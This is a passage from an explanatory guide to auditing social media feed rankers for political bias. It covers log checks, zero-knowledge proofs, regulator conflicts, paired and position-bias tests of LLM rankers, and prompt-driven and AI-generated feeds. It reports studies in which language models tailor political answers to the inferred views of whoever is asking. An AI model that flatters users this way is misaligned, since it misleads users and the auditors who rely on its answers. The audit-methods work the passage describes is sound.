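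4. The auditor picks logged requests at random, runs them again on the recorded version and checks that the scores match, allowing for tiny differences between computers.

An auditor can use the recordings to check whether the logs are accurate, and the reruns to check whether the disclosed ranker could have produced those logs. Both checks are needed because a company could invent logs that fit the model it wants to show.

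An auditor needs more recordings to catch a rarer deception. If the company uses an undisclosed ranker for 1% of requests, 300 independent, randomly chosen recordings have a 95% chance of including at least one such request (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 recordings for the same chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, however. If the undisclosed ranker runs only in a phone app and every volunteer uses a desktop browser, their recordings won't include it.

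Some mismatches will be harmless, since a browser extension may miss a post or an advertisement may push one down the page. The auditor should decide in advance how many mismatches are acceptable, and check whether political or sexual posts account for an unusual share of them.

#### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography offers a way to do the rerun without giving the auditor the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, which here are the model's weights. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the hashes above. When it scores a post, it also produces a proof that this exact model, given these inputs, outputs this score. Anyone with the commitment and the inputs can check the proof.

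In 2023, after Twitter published its ranker's design but not the trained weights, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed that the company prove cryptographically that its scores came from that ranker, without revealing the weights. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) built a system that could prove the output of Twitter's ranking model. Producing a proof took several minutes on a powerful server, while checking it took a fraction of a second. At five minutes a post, proving the scores of 1,000 candidates for one feed would take about 83 hours on one machine. Proving only the 35 posts shown would take about three hours, but it wouldn't show that the other candidates had lower scores.

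Proofs for larger models take more computation, though the methods are improving. *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a company could prove a small random sample of requests but not every feed. It would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

A valid proof doesn't show that the user's history was accurate, that the candidate pool was complete, or that the posts reached the screen in the order of their scores. The company could remove one party's posts before ranking and still prove every remaining score. Nor does a proof show that the model is fair, since a ranker that reliably gives right-wing insults high scores would still produce valid proofs. Proofs are therefore most useful for the rerun, and the auditor still needs recorded feeds to measure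 exposure.

### When the inspector is a government

A government that can fine a platform over political ranking can influence that ranking without giving an order. A company that fears a fine might show fewer posts that criticize the government, or stop showing political posts altogether, and users could not tell that regulation was the reason.

Politicians take a close interest in these cases. About fifty members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission on its enforcement of the DSA just before it stepped up the X inquiry in January 2025 (Agence Europe). In October 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders and warned of interference in France's 2027 presidential election (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). Such complaints may be justified, but the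 politicians making them have a stake in which posts voters see. The US administration, meanwhile, is pressing the EU to scale back its enforcement.

X made a version of this argument in France, where it objected to the experts it believed would examine its algorithm, including the mathematician David Chavalarias (NDTV's *Musk's X Calls French Foreign Interference Probe "Politically Motivated", Refuses To Cooperate*). X may have got its facts wrong, judging by aggregoctt's *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*. The prosecutor's office replied that its investigators were bound by confidentiality, which protects the company's secrets but also prevents the public from checking for bias. Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, made the investigation look less impartial by calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation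 in a book about their confrontation while the case was still open (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

Under the DSA's safeguards, a company can see the evidence and answer it before the Commission decides, and can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission is a political body as well as the enforcer. The legal scholar Ilaria Buri warned in 2022 that its other policy goals could conflict with that role, and handing enforcement to an independent agency would reduce the conflict.

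Regulators testing a feed could fix their definitions before collecting data, apply the same test to every political party, and have a court or a panel acceptable to both sides choose the experts. They could keep the methods secret during the case and publish them afterwards, along with the results for all parties. If they then order changes, targeting a ranking signal is safer than targeting a viewpoint. An order to stop using viewing time to rank posts might still help some parties more than others, but it doesn't require an official to decide which opinions people should see less of.

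## Can the ranking model be tested directly?

An auditor who can prompt a language model, or who has a copy of a ranker, can look for bias without a live feed. The auditor gives the model chosen posts and records how it orders them. Because the auditor can change one detail and keep the rest fixed, that detail's effect is easier to isolate than in a live feed, where the candidate pool, the user's history and the day's news all change at once. However, the test doesn't measure what users saw.

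### Choosing ten posts from a hundred

In a large test of this kind, Pagan and colleagues had language models pick ten posts out of 100. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as of around the end of 2025, and drew each list at random from 5,000 posts on Twitter, Bluesky or Reddit. The baseline was therefore the candidate pool. The models received only the first 200 characters of each post, without likes or author information.

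The team used six versions of the prompt. The neutral one was "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get the most engagement, inform people or start a debate. Three models, three platforms and six prompts make 54 combinations, and the team ran 100 lists for each. Their figure of 540,000 selections counts every post on those lists, but the models picked 54,000 posts, in 5,400 answers.

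| Feature of the post | Variance explained | Average change from pool to picks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation score (0 to 1) | 5.5% | +0.13 |
| Topic | 2.3% | Depends on the prompt |
| Toxicity score (0 to 1) | 1.7% | +0.002 |
| Author's politics (Twitter only) | 1.3% | Left +9.0 points, right −4.2 points |

Variance explained is 0% for a feature that doesn't help predict which posts the model picks, and 100% for one that predicts them perfectly. All four figures are small, but the shift in exposure can still be large. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the Twitter posts in the pool and about 26.9% of those picked, an amplification ratio of 50%. Their posts had roughly a 15% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 9% for posts by right-leaning authors. Knowing an author's politics hardly helps to predict whether the model will pick a single post, because it leaves out most posts from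 both sides.

Right-leaning authors still had about 39% of the places on average, well ahead of left-leaning authors, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the models invert the platform's political composition.

The models' preference for polarising posts depended heavily on the prompt. It was strongest when they had to find posts that would start a debate (+0.23), but nearly as strong under the neutral prompt (+0.21). It averaged only about 0.02 under the "general audience" and "viral" prompts, and some combinations on Twitter showed no such preference. A company therefore doesn't get a neutral ranking by giving its model no objective.

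Claude's picks scored 0.138 higher on toxicity than the pool when it selected engaging posts and 0.103 lower when it selected informative ones. Gemini's shifts were similar, and GPT-4o mini's were in the same directions but smaller. The increases and decreases largely cancel out in the table's near-zero average.

The political tilt also depended on the prompt. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points under the debate prompt and 14.4 under the neutral one, but nothing under the viral prompt. Right-leaning authors gained 3.6 points under the engagement prompt.

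The political result is the least reliable. The Twitter posts came from only 279 authors, and the labelling models gave matching political labels to about 177 of them. A few prolific authors whose style the ranking models favoured could account for much of the tilt, and the significance tests treated every post as independent. The rankings also weren't personalised, so they can't show how a model would rank posts for a particular user.

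### The same test with surveyed authors

In a November 2026 follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues avoided guessing authors' politics by using 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had described their own politics in a YouGov survey. Given only the text, the models over-represented left-leaning authors by 3.8 points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, and under-represented centrists by 4.9 and the centre-right by 2.4. This looks more like a preference for people with strong views than a simple tilt to the left. After the researchers accounted for topic, length, tone and similar features, left-leaning authors still had a significant advantage with all three models, but right-leaning authors no longer had one with any of them.

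The follow-up also varied the information the models received about each post. With text alone, the models over-represented Republican authors by 1.3 points. When the prompt also contained likes, retweets, follower counts and the authors' survey answers, the models under-represented them by 2.5 points. Across all the groups studied, adding the survey answers to the engagement data changed the results little. A live ranker normally has engagement data, so a text-only test could get the direction of its political tilt wrong.

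The follow-up replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash and otherwise used the same models, so it provides little evidence about newer ones. No replication with the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published.

### Paired tests

Posts by left-leaning and right-leaning authors differ in many ways besides politics. A paired test removes those differences by giving the model two versions of one post:

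1. The auditor writes a post with a gap, such as "The ___ candidate will hold a town hall in Dayton on Tuesday", and fills it with each party's name. The gap could instead hold a man's or a woman's name, or the name of a news source.
2. The auditor puts both versions into a list of other posts, at random positions.
3. The model ranks the list. The auditor then swaps the two versions' positions and runs it again, in case the model favours one part of the list.
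4. The auditor repeats this with many different posts and counts how often each party's version comes out ahead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a similar swap for language models that grade answers. The first answer gets label A and the second gets label B, then the labels switch while the wording and punctuation stay the same.

Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs, and the version naming party A ranks higher in 285 of them. If the party made no difference, the expected number would be 250, with a standard deviation of 11.2 (half the square root of 500).

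z = (285 − 250) ÷ 11.2 = 3.1

The model ranked party A's version higher 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 61%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large from 50%, in either direction, about twice in a thousand tests.

This calculation assumes 500 independent pairs. If the auditor wrote 50 posts and made ten slight variations of each, the pairs within each set would resemble one another, like posts from the same sock puppet. With a correlation of 0.2 within each set, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Dividing the z of 3.1 by the square root of 2.8 gives about 1.9, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Running the same pair ten times gives a steadier result for that pair but doesn't increase the number of pairs.

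A 57% result also doesn't mean that party A would get 57% of the exposure, because two versions of one post will usually score almost the same and a tiny preference can decide which comes first. To get closer to measuring exposure, the auditor can put each version in turn among the same 99 other posts, repeat this with many lists, and count how often each version reaches the top ten. Suppose party A's version does so in 60 of 500 lists and party B's in 50, which is 20% more often for party A. If both versions reach the top ten in 45 of the same lists, then only party A's does in 15 and only party B's does in 5. The comparison depends on those 20 lists, and its z is (15 − 5) ÷ √20, or 2.2.

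Researchers have mostly applied such swaps to sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. In every domain, every model was more likely to select an item when it was labelled as coming from a website the model favoured rather than one it disfavoured. When a worse item from a favoured site was set against a better one from a disfavoured site, the models that chose only one of the two typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences, so these preferences may not disappear as models improve.

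These tests didn't involve politics, but others come closer to it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* includes news recommendation among its tasks and finds that several models keep favoring certain sources even when the prompt tells them not to. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that language models tend to cite left-leaning news sources more. If a prompted ranker behaves the same way, an outlet could gain or lose reach because of its name.

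### When a swap changes more than the party

"Democrats block bill to expand abortion access" and "Republicans block bill to expand abortion access" differ by one word, but the second is much more plausible. A ranker that moves implausible posts down would rank the second higher without favouring either party.

This alone could produce the result in the worked example. Suppose party A's version is more plausible in 300 of the 500 pairs and party B's in the other 200. A ranker that ignores party but picks the more plausible version 85% of the time would choose party A's version in 255 of the first group and 30 of the second, for a total of 285. The auditor would calculate the same z of 3.1 even though the ranker has no party preference.

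A party's name can also change what a sentence means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, found that language models use party labels as context when they judge whether a political statement is positive or negative, but also reproduce biases in the human-written data they learned from. A paired test alone can't separate legitimate use of context from prejudice. Tests that change the source's name have the same problem, because a reader has good reason to trust an earthquake warning from a seismological institute more than one from a gossip site.

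Auditors can first ask people from both parties to rate how plausible each version is, and keep an equal number of pairs that favour each side. They can also use events that either party could plausibly be involved in, such as the town hall in Dayton. But posts about such events are duller than most political posts in a real feed, and a model might treat the parties alike in event notices but differently in arguments about immigration. For arguments, auditors could match a typical post from each side for length, tone and quality, though the wording will still differ.

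Auditors can also test a third version with no party named, which would help to show whether the ranking model promotes party A or demotes party B. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements. The models judged identical text differently depending on its supposed author, with a strong bias against Chinese authorship, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. The university advises running the same questions with and without the source.

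### The order of the list

The order in which a prompted model receives its candidates can affect how it ranks them. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models rank lists of 25 films or books, and shuffled each list 20 times. They removed randomness from the models' answers, so only the shuffling could change a ranking. Two shuffles of the same list typically produced rankings that put 15% to 21% of the pairs of items in opposite orders.

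Combining the rankings from three shuffles of the list made the results more consistent. Another correction gave items at every list position a more even chance of reaching the top five, but rankings from different shuffles then had almost nothing in common. Auditors should therefore check whether the model gives similar rankings when the list is reordered, as well as whether items at every position have an even chance of ranking highly.

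Song and colleagues rotated every list until each item had appeared once at each position. For lists of 100 posts, this would take 100 runs per version, or 100,000 runs for 500 pairs. It would take fewer runs to pick a random position for each pair, use it for both versions in turn, and let the differences average out over the 500 pairs.

Randomising the order can also remove an effect that real users experience. If a platform always lists posts from strangers last, and its model favours the end of the list, those posts will rank higher. An auditor who knows the platform's usual order should test that order as well as random ones. Some rankers won't have this problem. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives nearly the same ranking whatever order the posts are listed in.

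### Who the model thinks is asking

Language models often adapt their answers to the person they appear to be talking to. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave political survey questions to six models in April 2026 and changed only how the person asking introduced themselves. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on the 500 questions that most divided the two parties.

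| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models seemed to respond as if it were a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel asked them which answer that person wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models named the one that Democrats prefer. Models' explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong, and the models may have treated "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction. But the experiment shows that a prompt that doesn't identify the user isn't necessarily neutral.

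The models in this experiment answered questions rather than ranking posts, so their rankings may not shift as far. The finding still matters for auditors, because a prompt that reads like a political questionnaire may bring out behaviour that users never encounter. A better test uses the product's own prompt and format, and is repeated with different descriptions of the user.

A ranker that gives conservatives more conservative posts may just be personalising their feeds, so the auditor has to compare users on both sides. Suppose the ranker places a post's right-wing version above its left-wing version 70% of the time for conservative users, and does the reverse 70% of the time for progressive users. It then favours each group's own side equally. If the figures were 80% for conservatives and 55% for progressives, each group's own side would still rank higher more often than not, but the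 right-wing version would rank higher 62.5% of the time overall, given equal numbers of users.

Results can also change between model releases. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed randomly assigned political views. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Refusals also varied with the user's views. Claude gave a position on abortion to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. In a ranking test, the auditor should count refusals and incomplete lists, because discarding them could hide a difference between parties.

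### From a test model to a live feed

X's ranker, Phoenix, doesn't process the words of a post, so Timoneda's result for the Grok chatbot isn't evidence that X's feed favours conservatives, even though both carry the Grok name. Pagan and colleagues' results are more relevant to products that prompt a language model to choose posts, such as Attie, Bluesky's feed builder, which runs on Claude, than to Phoenix, which they don't describe. But those products' prompts, user preferences and candidate posts would differ from those in the test.

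A paired test of Phoenix could be misleading. If an auditor changed "Democrat" to "Republican" in a post but kept the same post and author identifiers, the model would receive the same input. All 500 pairs would tie, and the auditor might report perfect neutrality. Publishing the two versions as separate posts would give them different identifiers, but then the scores could differ for reasons unrelated to the wording. Swapping a Democratic senator's identifier for a Republican's would also change the scores, but each identifier stands for a different audience and history, so the test would not isolate the effect of party.

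Auditors could use X's small released model to practise these tests and find errors in them, but the results wouldn't necessarily hold for the production model.

Rewritten posts are a much better way to test the labels that Grok writes for X. An auditor could swap the political party named in 500 posts and count how often each version gets a label that limits its reach. But outsiders would have to guess X's instruction, and Pagan and colleagues' results show how much a different instruction can change the outcome. X or a regulator could run the test with the real prompts and model.

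Someone with access to the platform's records could check whether Phoenix's forecasts are equally accurate for both parties' posts. Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance of a like for each of 100,000 showings of party A's posts and 100,000 of party B's. If users like party A's posts 4% of the time but party B's only 3%, the model is overestimating likes for party B's posts and probably ranking them higher than users' reactions justify. The check covers only posts that users were shown, so it could miss posts that users would have liked but the model ranked too low. Accurate forecasts also wouldn't rule out amplification compared with a chronological feed, because one party's supporters may like more posts.

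## What changes when the ranker can be instructed or the posts are generated?

Most methods so far assume that a ranker stays the same during a study, returns the same output for the same request, takes no instructions from users, and chooses among posts that already exist. Newer products can break each of these assumptions. An engagement transformer such as X's Phoenix breaks only the first, because X can change it without telling anyone. Phoenix makes the same forecasts from the same inputs, takes no written requests, and ranks existing posts.

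### Changes that outsiders don't see

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show users' posts to more of their mutual followers. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes the explanation that data on mutual follows "was missing from the algo", so people's friends appeared less in their replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of strangers.

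Bier didn't say how long the data had been missing. An auditor who recorded feeds that spring may have measured a faulty ranker without knowing it, and a study that ran from June to August would have averaged results from two different rankers. The tweak was probably the boost for friends' posts that Bier later credited with reducing ragebait, so it may not have been small. X had had a similar fault before. In LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by 'Significant Bug'*, Musk blames a bug for showing users fewer posts from the accounts they followed.

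A public change log, like the dated list suggested earlier for holdout experiments, would help auditors avoid mixing up versions of a ranker. It should also give the share of users who got each new version, because companies often release updates gradually. If an update adds 5 percentage points of political posts to a feed but has reached only 10% of users, the average feed gains half a point. Auditors also need their own records, because a company can't log a fault it hasn't noticed.

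The best record is a continuous panel, a group of people whose feeds the auditor records every day, so that when somebody suspects a change, the earlier data already exists. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), reports an informal version of this on one account. Accounts that thezvi followed supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in July, up from 27% in April. That fits Bier's explanation, but the test covered one person's feed on two occasions, and X may have changed other things in between. Some users said that nearly every post in their feeds now came from a mutual follower, so the effect may have varied a lot.

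The same post reports that Jonathan Stray and two other people measured this share in February and got 16%, 5% and 11%. Those figures and thezvi's 27% in April come from different people, so comparing them can't show whether X changed its feed. A panel avoids this problem by following the same people throughout.

The panel should include real users, because sock puppets could easily miss a fault like the one in July. A sock puppet that nobody follows back has no mutual followers, so missing data about mutual followers would hardly affect its feed.

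A before-and-after test also needs a way to remove the effect of the news. Suppose political posts rise from 20% to 26% of a panel's ranked feeds in the week after a suspected update, but also rise from 18% to 22% of the same people's chronological feeds because it was a busy week in politics.

change linked to the update = (26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2 percentage points

The auditor then checks how much the gap between the two feeds moves in ordinary weeks. If it moved by at least 2 points in six of the previous 20 weeks, this week's movement is poor evidence of an update. An auditor without a particular date in mind who tests all 52 weeks of a year at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms, so any alarm needs a stricter threshold or confirmation from a second panel.

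The chronological baseline can also change. According to thezvi, X's Following feed now has a "popular" and a "recent" order, and users have to select "recent" by hand. Auditing software that doesn't select it could record a ranked feed as the baseline. The measured amplification would then probably shrink even if the For You ranker hadn't changed.

An auditor with access to a prompted ranker or a labelling model could send it the same 500 posts every day. If the model suddenly gave many of them different labels, the auditor would know roughly when the company had changed the model or the prompt, even without an announcement.

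### Different answers to the same request

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Pagan and colleagues used 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the models' picks. They tested each combination on 100 different lists, which was a sensible way to estimate a model's average preferences but doesn't measure how much its picks would change if it received the same list again.

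No published audit appears to have measured this variation in a live social media feed, so it is a predicted problem. If it occurs, it could be wrong to assume that one recorded answer shows what the ranker prefers.

Suppose a list of 100 posts contains 20 political ones, and a model has to pick ten. A choice that ignored politics would include two political posts on average. An auditor sends the list once and gets four political posts, an apparent amplification of 100%. The auditor then sends the same list 49 more times, and across all 50 answers the model picks an average of 2.6 political posts, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

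standard error = 1.2 ÷ √50 = 0.17

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 2.9. The model favours the political posts on this list by about 30%, but the first answer happened to be unusually political.

Those 50 answers describe only one list, whose political posts may have been unusually interesting. To learn about the model's general preference, the auditor has to vary the lists too. Suppose the average number of political picks differs between lists with a variance of 1, and repeated answers to one list differ with a variance of 1.44 (1.2 squared). With L lists and R runs of each:

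variance of the overall average = 1 ÷ L + 1.44 ÷ (L × R)

The table applies this formula to three ways of spending 1,000 requests.

| Design | Standard error, in political posts per ten picks |
|---|---|
| 20 lists, 50 runs each | 0.23 |
| 500 lists, 2 runs each | 0.06 |
| 1,000 lists, 1 run each | 0.05 |

Sending each list once gives the most precise average, but the auditor can't tell how much of the variation comes from the model. Sending each list twice makes the average only slightly less precise and lets the auditor measure the model's variation. That variation matters when comparing two prompts, for instance, because an auditor with only one answer to each could mistake a random difference for an effect of the wording.

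An auditor could work more quickly from the platform's own records if the platform logs each post's probability of being selected. In the example, the probabilities of the 20 political posts would add up to about 2.6, so the auditor could find the average from a single request. The auditor could also tell whether a post missing from a feed had been ruled out, with a probability of zero, or was probably just unlucky, with a probability of, say, 20%.

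These probabilities are harder to obtain from a language model than from a ranker that draws posts by lottery. Each of the model's picks depends on the ones before it, so a log of one answer gives probabilities only along the sequence of picks the model made. The auditor can read each post's chance of being picked first from the log, but usually has to run the model repeatedly to estimate a post's chance of appearing in the top ten. The request logs described earlier should also record the temperature, so that the auditor can reproduce the model's behaviour in those runs.

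Phoenix doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't draw its forecasts at random. Two visits to X can still produce different feeds, since new posts arrive and the user's history changes. But an auditor who had the production model and the original inputs would need to run the model only once.

### Feeds that follow a user's request

Several platforms now let users describe what they want to see. Bluesky's Attie, for example, builds a whole feed from a description. It was invitation-only when Bluesky introduced it in March 2026 (The Next Web, *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control*, 2026). By October it could also make small games and websites but was still experimental (Mitchell, *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*, 2026).

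Meta and YouTube let users customize their feeds. Instagram users in the United States can add or remove topics for Reels, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users write "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and the request lasts three days (PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports that Facebook began accepting written prompts for its main feed and Reels in October 2026. YouTube has released a prompt-based "Custom Feed", according to a Hindi report from November, Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026).

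X has gone less far. In April 2026 it gave paying subscribers on iPhones early access to topic feeds curated by Grok. Bier said these combined Grok's "understanding of every post" with the algorithm's personalisation (Roth, in *X is going to let Grok curate your timeline*). If the politics feed leaned right, an auditor would have to check both which posts Grok classified as political and how the ranker ordered them. *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) shows a prototype with a text box containing the request "More funny content, less politics". X doesn't appear to have released the prototype.

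When users can instruct the ranker, extra exposure compared with a chronological feed is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who asks for election news should get more politics, so the user's request is a more useful baseline.

#### How a request becomes a feed

The research system in *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps between a request and a feed. Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it in July and August 2025.

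1. GPT-4o turns the user's description into suggested sources and a list of what to include or limit. The user can edit both.
2. The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours. These posts form the candidate pool.
3. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's rules, and the system removes posts that score 0.
4. The system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses. Popularity counts likes, reposts and replies, so engagement can still influence the feed.

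The request therefore helps determine the pool as well as the order. Suppose a user asks for important news, and the model suggests 20 left-leaning newspapers and five right-leaning ones. Even if the model then scored every post fairly, the feed would lean left, and comparing the feed with the pool wouldn't reveal the lean.

Seven people checked whether Bonsai followed its instructions by each comparing 60 posts with the written rules for the feeds that contained them. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts that should have been excluded. An eighth person's judgements agreed well with theirs (kappa 0.77). This comparison is a simple form of the request-based baseline, and the 7% is an observed failure. However, the raters hadn't written the requests themselves, so they could judge only whether a post matched the words. The figures also don't show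 whether the errors favoured one political side.

#### "Less politics" and "important news"

Two hypothetical users show how an auditor could measure such errors. One asks for "less politics" but doesn't say how much less, so the auditor needs to know what the feed would have contained without the request. The auditor can find this out by comparing matched accounts, one with the request and one without. On Threads, the auditor could also alternate three days with the request and three days without it on the same account, though the user's likes in one period may affect the feed in the next.

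| Kind of post | Share without the request | Share with "less politics" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 9% | 3% | −67% |
| Right-leaning | 9% | 8% | −11% |
| Neutral political | 9% | 7% | −22% |
| All political | 27% | 18% | −33% |

The feed followed the request in that political posts fell by a third, but right-leaning posts rose from half of the partisan posts to almost three-quarters, which the user hadn't asked for. The auditor can measure this shift as the gap between the percentage cuts to left- and right-leaning posts, here 56 points. The gap would be zero if the system had cut both by the same proportion. A preference for the right could explain the gap, but the model might instead be worse at recognising right-leaning posts as political, for example because more of them are jokes.

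The other user asks for "important news", and the model has to decide what is important. The auditor can mix posts from the feed with omitted posts from the same pool, then ask the user to rate them without saying which are which. One measure of departure from the request is the share of posts in the feed that the user considers unimportant or not news.

That measure could miss a political tilt that the user agrees with. The auditor can therefore also have people from both parties rate the posts and keep only those that both groups consider important. Suppose 50 of these posts favour the left and 50 favour the right, and the feed included 30 of the left-leaning posts and 20 of the right-leaning ones. The departure is 20 percentage points (60% − 40%). With so few posts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty, so the auditor would need more posts before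 drawing a conclusion.

The second user might want to see an election result that the first wants to avoid. Opposite changes in their feeds could cancel out in a platform-wide average, as they could for the personas on X, so auditors should report results separately for each kind of request.

#### What the request can't settle

A user's request can itself be politically one-sided. One Bonsai participant asked for trustworthy, neutral sources but accepted "a bit of liberal bias" and wanted no conservative outlets. A feed that followed this instruction perfectly would look strongly biased next to a chronological one. A ranker can also follow a request and still fail, for example by showing pornography to a 13-year-old who asks for it. Auditors should therefore report the request-based measure alongside the older ones.

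Some departures from users' instructions have ordinary causes. A Bonsai participant asked for posts by people in the local area, but the system had no location data and suggested posts anyway. A company may also decline part of a request. Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, notes that Meta will consider what users want "within reason". Controls also differ by region and device, according to Meta's *User Control*, so two volunteers on the same app may not have the same options.

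1492.vision's *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026) describes six months of tracking Google Discover, a feed of articles and other web content. Google turns a request such as "less anxiety-inducing news" into instructions to show more or less of certain things. With a record of those instructions, an auditor could check whether the system had reduced crime stories, war reports or criticism of one party. 1492.vision, which sells services to publishers, also says that written requests mostly bring up content that had hardly ever circulated in Discover. If so, an auditor can't substitute the ordinary feed's candidate pool for an instructed feed's.

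"Dear Algo" requests on Threads are public, so researchers can test requests that people have actually made instead of inventing them. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feeds (Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*), which lets researchers give many accounts identical wording. However, the public requests aren't a fair sample of what people want, because few users will publicly ask to see less pornography.

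### Feeds of AI-made posts

Meta's Vibes is a video feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. Social Media Today reports that it began inside the Meta AI app and that Meta later started testing a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. It is unclear how far Meta had extended that test by late 2026. Users can scroll through, remix and share one another's clips, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026), so Vibes probably still has a candidate pool of existing clips. Most of the usual auditing methods should therefore work.

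Suppose 1% of the clips in such an app are sexual, but 5% of the clips people see are. The ranker, or the step that picks its candidates, is amplifying sexual clips by 400%. If they were also 1% of the clips people see, they would reflect what users and the video model had made, and changing the ranker would target the wrong part of the system.

Remixing could make a post's reach harder to measure. If users make 200 near-identical versions of a misleading election clip and each gets 500 views, no single version looks important, but together they have 100,000 views. Auditors should group close copies before counting views.

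If a system made a new clip for each viewer instead of choosing among existing ones, there would be no candidate pool, and auditors would have no rejected clips to compare with the ones it showed. Generative retrieval can also work without a separate pool, but it still selects items from a catalogue. Vibes doesn't appear to make clips for each viewer, so what follows concerns a possible future feed. Auditors could use three measurements in place of the comparison with rejected clips.

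The auditor repeatedly generates clips by sending an innocent request, such as "people at the beach", from many fresh accounts, then counts the sexual clips. The accounts are fresh because results from a single account would not be independent if the system learned from each viewing. If none of 300 clips is sexual, the true rate is probably below 1%. When no sexual clips are found, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is usually approximated as 3 divided by the number of clips.

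**Matched requests** work like the paired tests of rankers. The auditor asks for "a funny clip about a Democratic senator" 200 times and makes the same request about a Republican senator 200 times. Suppose 40 clips in the first group (20%) and 16 in the second (8%) are demeaning. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19. This would be good evidence that the system treats the two requests differently, but it would not show how many people see demeaning clips, because few users may make such requests.

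Auditors can measure absolute exposure rates by having volunteers record what they see in normal use, then reporting the number of sexual, political or deceptive clips per 1,000. This count needs no baseline, as with overtly harmful posts in ordinary feeds. It can't show whether the system favours such clips, so auditors should also report what the volunteers had requested.

A feed that makes its own posts might also push people further into a narrow interest than today's feeds can. An ordinary ranker can show only videos that people have uploaded, so it may run out of videos about extreme dieting and have to show milder ones. A generator that learned from viewing time could keep making new extreme dieting videos for as long as the person watched. To detect this, auditors would have to record the same accounts for weeks, because a test of the first 300 clips could end before the feed had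 changed.
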